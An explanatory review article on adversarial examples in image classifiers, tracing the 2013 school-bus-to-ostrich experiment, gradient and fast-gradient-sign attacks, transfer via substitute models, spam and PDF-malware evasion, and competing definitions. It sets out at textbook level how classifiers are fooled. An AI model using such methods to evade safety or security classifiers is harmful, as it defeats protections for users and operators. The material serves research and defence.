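# "The school bus looks like an ostrich": adversarial examples in image classifiers and the wider adversarial input domain

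## How a school bus came to be classified as an ostrich

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a school bus. In 2013 seven researchers changed the photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, but a neural network that had classified the original correctly labelled the altered copy "ostrich". They altered photographs of other things in the same way, and the network labelled every altered copy in their figure an ostrich.

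The pictures come from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. The figure's caption names only the ostrich, so readers have had to identify the original images by eye. *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a bright yellow school bus. *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman*, in Nautilus, uses a dog from the same set, and course notes from the University of Illinois list six types of image. The bus became the best-known example. By 2018 it was familiar enough that *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, used it as the stock case in the first sentence of its abstract.

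### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. AlexNet, the network in the ostrich experiment, took images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, according to the original AlexNet paper as quoted in lecture slides from Hacettepe University. Each image was therefore 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Dividing by 255 puts them between 0 and 1, and distortions in this section are on that scale unless given in brightness levels.

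A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. AlexNet chose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of these classes are everyday objects, but others are obscure. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) mentions the dhole, a wild dog that many people couldn't name. The list has no entry for "none of these", so AlexNet gave every image one of the 1,000 labels.

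A neural network consists of many copies of one simple operation, called a neuron. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the total. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Neurons are arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. The first layer takes in the pixel values, and the last produces a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. AlexNet made this design famous in 2012 by winning the ImageNet image-recognition challenge by a wide margin.

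Developers set the network's parameters with a training program rather than by hand. They collect a training set of images, each labelled with the right class, and choose a loss, which is a number that is high when the network gives the right class a low score and near zero when the right class gets almost all of the score. The program then adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the average loss. To test the result, the developers run the network on a test set of images not used in training. In *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, compared using the same images for both purposes to handing a student the exam paper together with the answers.

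Image classifiers had only recently begun to do well on test sets when one classified an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich. Goodfellow, one of the seven authors, recalls that until about 2013 classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that hardly anybody was interested in an artificially produced one. The ostrich label was surprising because the network had classified the original picture correctly, as it did most test photographs.

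Two more ideas are needed to follow the experiment, and the first is the gradient. With a trained network's parameters held fixed, a slight increase in one pixel's brightness slightly raises or lowers the loss. The gradient lists the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the image, and a computer can work out the whole list in a single calculation. Training uses the same mathematics, but it holds the images fixed and calculates the rates for the parameters. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates the use of the gradient with a picture of an airplane. The gradient gives the direction of change that increases the probability of "cat", and changing the picture slightly in that direction produces an airplane that the model classifies as a cat.

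The other notion is a norm, which measures how large a change is. The perturbation r is the list of amounts added to the pixel values of an image x, so the network receives x + r. The Euclidean norm of r is its ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A different norm measures only the largest change to any single value. Szegedy and colleagues measured Euclidean length and reported it as an average distortion per value, which is the length divided by the square root of the number of values.

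### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues posed a precise problem. Given a photograph x, a classifier f and a label l of the experimenter's choosing, find the shortest r that makes the classifier answer l:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here m is the number of values in the image. The last condition keeps each altered value between 0 and 1, so that x + r is still a valid image. For the bus, l was "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The researchers chose this target, so the label does not reflect any bias in the network towards ostriches.

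Gradient methods fail on the problem in this form. A label is all or nothing: under almost any tiny change to the bus it remains what it was, so there is no slope to follow. The researchers therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss, and calculated that loss as though l were the right answer:

$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

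The loss term falls as the network's score for "ostrich" rises. The other term grows with the size of the change to the image, and the number c sets that term's weight. With a small c, as a FutureLearn course explains, the optimisation focuses on changing the classification and may produce quite a large perturbation. With a very large c, the optimisation leaves the bus nearly as it was, and the label does not change.

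For a given c, the researchers minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine. L-BFGS repeatedly steps downhill, using the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can take better steps than it could with the current gradient alone. The researchers repeated this for different values of c to find the one at which the classifier only just labelled the image "ostrich". At that value, r is about as short as the method can make it.

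The routine is not guaranteed to find the shortest r. For a neural network, the optimization problem has many local minima, and the search may settle in one that is not the lowest. OpenAI gives this as a reason why these attacks are so hard to explain theoretically. A better search could only find smaller perturbations, so the sizes in the 2013 paper are upper limits on the change needed to fool the network. The procedure also needs full access to the network, because computing the gradient directly requires its parameters.

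For AlexNet, the perturbations were tiny. Their average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508, or about 1.7 on a 255-step brightness scale, so a typical colour value moved by less than two steps. The Euclidean length of such a perturbation is about 2.5, roughly the same as that of changing six of the 150,528 values from fully dark to fully bright and leaving the rest alone. The published figure shows the correctly classified originals on the left, the versions classified as ostriches on the right, and the perturbations between them. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* notes that the perturbations are magnified in the figure. At their true strength, they would be invisible to a reader.

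According to the caption, the examples in the figure were "strictly randomly chosen", with no selection afterwards. The figure therefore doesn't show only the few successes from a much larger set, and the weakness was not confined to a few photographs close to the border between two classes. Sixty-four images and one network are still a narrow base, but the paper also reports imperceptible perturbations for other models, including one that only had to decide whether an image contained a car.

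*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports that the researchers were trying to visualise what a network had learned by finding the smallest change to an image that would change the class the network assigned to it. They expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. If the network's notion of an ostrich resembled a person's, turning a bus into an ostrich should have required adding something like a neck and feathers. Instead, the image that the network classified as an ostrich still looked like a bus.

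### Handwritten digits, random noise and transfer

Most of the paper's measurements come from a simpler task, recognizing handwritten digits. The images are from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures with 784 pixels each, divided into ten classes. Networks for this task are small, so the researchers could train several and test whether digits altered to fool one also fooled the others.

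The error of the attacked networks rose to 100% at average distortions near 0.06. The search continues until the label changes, so this error rate shows only that the search always succeeded. The size of the distortion is more informative. It is about 15 brightness levels out of 255, much more than AlexNet required, but the digits are still easy to read.

Random noise gives a sense of how little that is. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the digits, which means that each pixel changed by an independent random amount from a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1, as wide as the entire range from black to white, people could barely make out the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. This noise was some sixteen times as large as the adversarial perturbations that left no digit correctly classified. (The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties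 of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), gives the noise level as 0.1. The barely legible digits fit the paper's own figure of 1 much better.)

Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014 and concluded from this comparison that the effect cannot depend on the magnitude of the noise alone, so its structure must also matter. A random perturbation changes some pixels in the direction that raises the loss and others in the direction that lowers it, so most of the effect cancels. The search used by Szegedy and colleagues chooses the direction for every pixel. There are several competing explanations, discussed later, for why such a small perturbation is enough once the directions are right.

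Each training run starts from random parameters and ends with different ones, so structure of that sort might have been peculiar to one network. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the digit data in two. They trained networks with different numbers of neurons in their layers on one part, and a network with the original architecture on the other. They then made adversarial digits against one network and gave the same images to the rest.

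The altered digits still caused errors in other networks, but fewer. A network with a different architecture misclassified 26.2% of them, and the network trained on separate data misclassified 5.9%. When the researchers amplified the perturbations without changing their pattern, the rates rose to 98% and 43%.

The claim usually drawn from these figures needs qualifying. At their original size, the perturbations transferred weakly to a network with separate training data, fooling it on about one digit in seventeen. Transfer became strong only when the perturbations were enlarged. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the search had made each perturbation barely large enough to fool one network, and such a perturbation is likely to fall just short for another. The results for the enlarged perturbations are better evidence that the two networks had weak directions in common, since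 43% is far too high a rate to explain by quirks specific to one network.

Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, an attacker does not need to see the target's parameters. They can train their own network, use its gradients to make adversarial examples, and try those on the target. Goodfellow calls transfer the basis of many of the attacks that people carry out without inside knowledge of the system they are attacking.

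### Spam filters, and who was first

Shalizi wrote in his notes that, to be fair to neural networks, someone ought to try the same thing on a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Someone had already done so and published the work before the ostrich paper came out.

The research that led to the school bus result began with spam. A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. Biggio and Roli date the first studies of how to defeat such filters to 2004, with work by Dalvi and colleagues and soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek. The attacker misspells words that count against the message and adds words that count in its favour, starting with those that have the largest weights, so that few changes are needed and the message stays readable.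 The weights in such a filter are the gradient of its score, so the spammer is doing roughly what Szegedy and colleagues later did to an image of a bus, except that the changes to the image had to be invisible.

For a while researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be immune. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files using a support vector machine more complicated than a simple weighted sum. Their strongest attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past it. They suspected that the classifier's complexity protected it, but said they had no rigorous explanation. Biggio's group thought the attack had failed because it was designed for simple weighted sums. The gradient shows which features to change in a complicated classifier just as well as in a simple one.

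In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues used gradients to evade support vector machines and neural networks that detected malware in PDF files. They also altered images of digits. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which presents a software library for such attacks, repeats the digit demonstration. A program modifies a handwritten 3 step by step until a classifier labels it a 7, and can then continue moving it further into the wrong class. The 2013 paper also included a form of transfer. The attackers trained a substitute classifier on their own data, and the files they made to evade it had a high probability of evading the real one.

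Who discovered adversarial examples therefore depends on what one counts. Biggio and Roli say the field's primary misconception is that it began in 2014, when the ostrich paper appeared at a conference, and complain that newcomers rediscovered what security researchers already knew. Goodfellow treats the two discoveries as concurrent. He grants that Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013 than the first version of the ostrich paper, which went online on 21 December, but he also mentions a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, as the earliest written record he has of Szegedy's work. An e-mail held by one participant is weak evidence of priority, and Biggio and colleagues were clearly the first to publish gradient attacks on neural networks. The ostrich paper introduced the name "adversarial examples", which Goodfellow says he coined while helping to write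 it, and the unexpected finding that a change too small for people to see is enough to mislead a network that recognises photographs well.

That finding drew wide attention. ICLR, the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, credits it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences, and made it runner-up for its first test-of-time award in 2024, as New York University reported in *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*. The picture's success also led people to associate adversarial inputs with changes that nobody can see, although the spammers of 2004 had not needed to hide theirs. In 2021, Dstl set out which inputs a safety assessment should consider. It defined an "adversarial domain" of all the inputs an algorithm may receive while somebody is deliberately attacking it, and described this concept as "related to, but wider than" the one in which a school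 bus looks like an ostrich.

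## What counts as an adversarial example

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in two senses. In the wide sense, which OpenAI adopted in 2017, it means any input deliberately designed to make a model make a mistake. In the narrow sense, it means an input like the altered school bus, which differs only slightly from a picture the model classified correctly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition in the literature and noted that recent work often assumed the narrow one.

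### The narrow definition in five conditions

Let x be the original input and r the perturbation. The altered input x + r is an adversarial example in the narrow sense if:

1. the model classifies x correctly;
2. r is small, meaning that its norm is no larger than a stated limit, usually written ε;
3. x + r has the same true label as x;
4. the model gives x + r a different label from the one it gave x;
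5. somebody chose r in order to cause this.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, formally define an adversarial example as a slightly changed version of a correctly classified input that makes the classifier give a different answer. They assume the true label stays the same because people should still see the same thing if the limit on the size of the change is small enough, and most of the problems with the definition come from this assumption.

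Requiring that the classifier label the original image correctly separates failures caused by an attack from those that were already there. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of four classifiers trained to withstand attack. The best one correctly labels 79.7% of a sample of ImageNet photographs. When an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, its accuracy falls to 62.3%. The classifier is therefore wrong about 37.7% of the photographs under attack, but it was already wrong about 20.3% without the attack, so only the remaining 17.4% yield adversarial examples in the narrow sense.

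An image is an adversarial example only in relation to a particular model. Elsayed and colleagues made images to fool ten networks at once, then tried them on two others. The images fooled those two between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the type of image. The rest failed on the new networks, although the pixels were the same.

Without the condition on choice, accidental errors would count too. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes pictures of a swimming alligator that a classifier labelled as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel. If it had labelled one frame correctly and the next "lynx", the other four conditions might well hold, but nobody would have chosen the second frame to cause the error.

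### Size is a poor guide to meaning

The size limit is supposed to keep the true label fixed, but ordinary norms do this badly. For example, anyone would read a white vertical bar, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black image of 28 by 28 pixels as a 1. Moving the bar one pixel to the right turns one column of 20 pixels from white to black and another from black to white, so the Euclidean length of the change is √40, or about 6.3. The digit is still a 1, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

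If the bar is returned to its original position and a horizontal stroke 8 pixels long and 2 thick is added to the left of its top end, the digit becomes a 7. Only 16 pixels change, so the Euclidean length of the change is √16, or 4. Any Euclidean limit loose enough to permit the harmless shift also permits this change of digit. The shift also changes more pixels than the added stroke does, and the largest change to any single pixel is the same in both.

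Photographs have the same problem. If each of the 150,528 values in an AlexNet image differs from its neighbour by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting the picture by one pixel produces a change of length 19, nearly eight times that of the perturbations in the 2013 experiment. Tramèr and colleagues needed a change of the same length to replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. They also added random noise of that length to the goldfinch photograph, and the noise was imperceptible.

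A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every image with the same true label as x closer to x than any image with a different label. With such a measure, one could keep one labelled example of each class, give each new image the label of the nearest example, and never make a mistake. The proof does not rule out imperfect measures that improve on Euclidean distance.

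### When the true label changes and the answer does not

If a network classifies the bar with the added stroke as a 7, a small, deliberate change has altered its answer, but the new answer is correct. The condition on the true label excludes such cases.

The network might instead go on answering "1". Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance-based adversarial example, in which a small change gives the input a new true label but the model keeps its old answer. It doesn't fit the narrow definition, because the true label changes and the model's answer doesn't. But it is still a mistake that an attacker can cause on purpose.

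The researchers made such images from MNIST digits. Given an 8, for example, their program looks for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. If that is a 3, the program groups the pixels where the two images differ into clusters and copies only some of the clusters onto the 8, to keep the change small. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label.

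By that standard, 55 of 100 images succeeded, with an average of about 26 changed pixels out of 784. A different version of the attack could alter every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it succeeded on 37 of 100 images. One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand under the same limit, and 88% of those succeeded.

The most telling test used a network that had been proved to keep the correct label on at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human viewers on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with them on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label will stay the same, and the right label had changed for many of these images.

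Among successful images with changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed with them on none. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but the other defended networks also agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

However, a limit of 0.4 allows changes of 102 brightness levels, while Reznik and colleagues built their classifiers to withstand only 4. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks could resist changes this large. For photographs, they cite a case where changes of 16 levels were enough to make a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. The result is therefore a reason for caution about raising the limit, and it matters less at 4 levels.

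### Whether people are immune

The true label is the one that competent people would give, so the narrow definition assumes that the perturbation doesn't fool people too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 with photographs altered to fool ten networks at once. In front of each network they put a filter that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels, which was visible but not enough to make anyone with time to look mistake a cat for a dog. The 38 viewers saw each picture for about a sixteenth of a second, followed by a flash of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

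Any damage to a picture might cause errors, so the researchers also showed pictures with the perturbation upside down. This keeps its size and texture but removes nearly all its effect on networks. The two networks not used to design the perturbations changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of these pictures. Most viewers were less accurate with the perturbation the right way up than upside down: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, a viewer might see an airplane with a perturbation designed to produce the answer "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, viewers chose the intended label more often than chance.

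*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that upright perturbations raised participants' error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. Its first experiment appears to use the same data as the earlier study, since the teams overlap and the participant numbers match. When another group judged cats and dogs with no time limit, the error rates were 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control. The researchers accept that some of the effect may come from large perturbations hiding useful parts of the picture.

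Their later experiments avoid that problem. They used changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels, set no time limit and recruited nearly 400 people for each experiment. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to choose which looked more like a cat. Both copies show the same omelette, so a consistent preference has to come from the perturbations.

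With changes of 2 levels, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that wasn't used to create the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, people's preference was 5 to 7 points above chance. When asked instead what a picture showed, people made few errors even at 16 levels.

The perturbations therefore affect people slightly, but don't fool them the way they fool the networks. The omelette's true label is still "omelette", and the perturbation slightly biases a choice that the picture leaves open. That bias, two choices in a hundred, was detectable only because so many people took part.

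Perturbations designed with adversarially trained networks have a far larger effect on what people report seeing. These networks are repeatedly attacked during training and taught the right labels for the altered images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used both ordinary and adversarially trained networks to design perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 30. Random changes of that length don't affect what people report seeing. Viewers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal.

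The ordinary network's perturbations barely affected viewers' answers. At the full length of 30, perturbations from an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of answers away from the original animal. When these perturbations targeted a particular animal, viewers chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

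A length of 30 is about twelve times that of the 2013 perturbations, so the experiment doesn't suggest that people could mistake the published bus for an ostrich. It does make it harder to tell whether a perturbation has deceived viewers or changed what the picture shows. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that theirs had deceived viewers, because people with enough time still saw the original class. That conclusion is less secure if most viewers, after most of a second, still see a turtle in a picture that originally showed a dog, because the picture may now be of a turtle. If it is, a network that still classifies it as a dog is making an invariance-based mistake, and a benchmark that takes its labels from the original photographs will count that answer as correct.

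### Inputs that nobody altered

Models also fail on inputs that weren't made by altering an original. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 unmodified photographs, which they called natural adversarial examples, in a set named ImageNet-A. They downloaded pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, removed those that the network ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked good ones from the rest by hand. They kept only 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. A network identified a candle in one photograph as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the photograph showed no pumpkin. Networks that weren't used to select the photographs also did badly on the set. DenseNet-121, for example, labelled about 2% of it correctly, though ordinary classifiers usually scored above 90% on normal photographs of the same classes.

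These photographs cannot meet the narrow definition because they contain no perturbation to measure. They meet the wide one if an adversary supplies them. The person who photographed the candle presumably just wanted a picture of it, but someone who searches the collection for a picture that a particular filter will misclassify, and then uploads it, is attacking the filter. Gilmer and colleagues hold that an adversarial example is special only because an adversary supplied it. On their view, a misclassified photograph is an ordinary error unless someone uploaded it to fool the classifier.

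"Fooling images", which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced in 2015, are artificial from the start. An evolutionary program generates patterns that resemble no familiar object but that a network labels with great confidence. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) shows examples that a network labelled "electric guitar" and "robin", and describes a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" with over 99% confidence.

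Researchers dispute whether people find these patterns meaningless. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), asked people to match such images with labels. When participants chose from 48 labels, about 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, where guessing would give 2%, and that none of the 335 participants agreed with it on half.

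Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test, in which all the labels suited the visible shapes. For the orange curve, the options were lighter, missile, table lamp and volcano. Agreement was 28.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance. People apparently make educated guesses from colour and shape rather than actually seeing a volcano.

Fooling images fit the wide definition awkwardly. In Tramèr and colleagues' formal version, an input is adversarial if somebody created it to make the model's answer differ from the true label, and images that people cannot classify have a special label of their own. A network with no "none of these" option is then wrong about every meaningless image, including plain static, though its confidence in those answers is the more serious fault. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*,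 keeps fooling images separate from adversarial ones and tests whether a classifier can reject them.

Reznik and colleagues made images that also have no original but that people can usually label. They used a picture-generating network to search for images that two adversarially trained classifiers would label differently, for example "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then each chose between the two labels for some of the 1,008 images. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time. The four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

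Those last figures understate how well the classifiers match people, because the two classifiers always disagree and so must match people half the time on average. The finding is that people didn't consistently side with any of the four. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that the researchers had not used to make the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Training a classifier to resist small changes to photographs evidently does little to determine how it labels pictures that differ more from those photographs.

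### Questions selected because a model failed

Researchers have since applied selection by failure to models that answer questions about text and images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote close variants, each of which also had to make some model fail, and grouped the questions into families of four. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

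The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Under a stricter measure, which requires four correct answers to every question in a family, they averaged 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues caution that they chose the questions to expose weaknesses, so the scores don't describe everyday use. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so they hadn't chosen the questions to target those models in particular.

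Some of the failures resemble the school bus example. When one of the top 12 models failed on a question in a family, it usually failed on only that one and answered the three close variants correctly every time. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. But the narrow definition doesn't apply, because there is no norm for measuring the distance between two such questions, and their correct answers may differ.

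The narrow definition also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. In the exam, models sometimes answered a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, and this inconsistency accounted for an average of about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure. An attack on such a model raises the probability of a mistake, so a definition would have to state how large an increase makes an input adversarial.

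### Which cases each definition includes

| Case | Small change, same meaning | Any input designed to cause a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| School bus classified as an ostrich | Yes | Yes |
| Digit shifted by one pixel to make a model misread it | Only if the size limit allows the shift | Yes |
| 1 altered into a 7, and the model answers "7" | No, the true label changed | No, the answer is right |
| 1 altered into a 7, and the model answers "1" | No, the true label changed and the answer did not | Yes |
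| Video frame that happens to be misread | No, nobody chose it | No |
| ImageNet-A photograph | No, there is no perturbation | Only if somebody supplies it to cause a mistake |
| Fooling image | No, there is no original | Yes, if any label counts as a mistake |
| Image on which two classifiers disagree | No, there is no original | Yes, for a classifier that gets it wrong |
| Question from *Humanity's First Exam* | No, there is no norm | Arguably, for the models used to select it |

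The narrow definition remains popular partly because it is easy to automate. A program can measure r, compare the model's two predictions and take the true label from the original photograph, without anyone looking at the result. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the wide definition is hard to work with because it requires the true label of whatever the attacker submits. Their automated search for invariance-based examples still needed 40 people to establish which digits had changed, and it was less effective than having one researcher alter the digits in an image editor.

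## Why many tiny pixel changes add up to a different answer

The perturbations that made AlexNet label photographs "ostrich" changed a typical colour value by less than two brightness levels out of 255. Changing one value by that amount has almost no effect on a network's answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the changes add up, because a network sums its inputs and an attacker can choose every change to push the total in the same direction. Goodfellow and Szegedy had both worked on the 2013 paper, which suggested a different cause.

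### One weighted sum

The effect appears even in a single neuron, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the products. Suppose that every weight has size m, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker may change each input by at most e. The attacker raises the sum the most by adding e to each input with a positive weight and subtracting e from each input with a negative weight. Each change adds e·m to the sum.

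If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, most of the effect cancels, and the typical remainder grows only with the square root of n:

$$\text{aligned changes: } e\,m\,n \qquad\qquad \text{random changes: about } e\,m\sqrt{n}$$

Alignment therefore multiplies the effect by √n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. If e is one brightness level, or 1/255, aligned changes shift the sum by about 590m. Switching a single value from fully dark to fully bright shifts it by only m, so the attacker gets the effect of switching 590 values completely without moving any of them by more than one level. Random changes of the same size shift the sum by about 1.5m. (Real weights differ in size, which lowers the factor a little. For weights that follow a bell curve it is about 310.)

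Ordinary image files round off any difference smaller than one brightness level, so a classifier shouldn't respond to changes that small. But the total shift grows with the number of inputs, even if the size of each change stays the same. With enough inputs, changes at the limit of what the file can record add up to a large shift.

In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) compared aligned and random changes on 200 ImageNet photographs. Their four test networks classified 81.8% of the unaltered pictures correctly on average. The researchers moved every colour value up or down by 0.02, about five brightness levels, so the perturbations were all the same size and differed only in which values went up and which went down. A random pattern made no difference to the networks' answers. A pattern calculated from one network, ResNet-50, cut average accuracy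 to 63.3%, and one averaged over 270 networks, none of them among the four, cut it to 13.2%. The claim that direction matters far more than size is the best-supported part of the linear account.

### The fast gradient sign method

A whole network is not one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought that most networks came close enough. The popular ReLU neuron outputs its total if the total is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines. Designers prefer such neurons because they make networks easier to train. If the network is nearly linear around an image x, a small perturbation r changes the loss by roughly a weighted sum of the entries of r, with the entries of the gradient g as the weights:

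$$\text{loss}(x+r)\approx\text{loss}(x)+g_1r_1+g_2r_2+\dots+g_nr_n$$

The best choice of r is then the same as for a single neuron. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises each value whose gradient entry is positive by ε and lowers each value whose entry is negative by ε:

$$r=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas the 2013 search needed many. For logistic regression, which classifies with a single weighted sum, the formula gives exactly the most damaging perturbation within the limit. For more complicated models, it gives an approximation.

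Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The softmax classifier in the table computes one weighted sum per class and has no hidden layers. In a maxout network, each neuron outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Images | Largest change per value | Error after the attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
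|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Before the attack, the logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of its digits. The researchers also changed how GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, classified a photograph. They set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an image file can record.

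The changes to the digits were much less subtle. A limit of 0.25 is 64 brightness levels, which distorts the image about four times as much as the 2013 search needed to on average. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this limit on the grounds that each pixel of a digit is essentially either ink or blank, so people can still read the result easily. The comparison with 2013 is a little unfair, since the earlier search looked for the smallest change that worked on each digit, while the new method applied one size to all.

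The success of such a crude method is evidence that networks are close to linear, and the researchers looked for more. When they varied ε over a wide range on a picture of a 4, the maxout network's class scores changed almost linearly, and its wrong answers stayed the same across wide ranges of ε. They also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose neurons respond only to inputs near a stored pattern and so are far from linear. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits.

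Linearity might also explain transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained for the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so they are vulnerable to the same pixel changes. To test this, they made adversarial digits with the maxout network and gave them to the softmax classifier and the RBF network. When the maxout network and the other model were both wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would match about 11% of the time. The higher agreement for the softmax classifier, which is linear, supports the hypothesis. But a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0 to almost any classifier, which would raise agreement even if the hypothesis were false.

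Petersen and Zech give precise conditions under which the linear argument holds for a ReLU network with two classes. The network divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region its score is a weighted sum plus a constant. Dividing the score by the length of its gradient gives the distance to the point where the answer would change, provided the region extends that far. If it does, and every image with a different true label is farther away, an adversarial example exists at just over that distance. The theorem doesn't establish how large a trained network's regions are, so whether the region extends far enough has to be checked for each image.

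### How layers multiply the effect

In a deep network, the change in one layer's output becomes the change in the next layer's input, and each layer can enlarge it. Szegedy and colleagues had calculated limits on this enlargement in 2013. For each layer k of AlexNet they found a number L, called a Lipschitz bound, such that changing the layer's input by r never changes its output by more than L times the length of r:

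$$\|\phi_k(x+r)-\phi_k(x)\|\le L_k\|r\|$$

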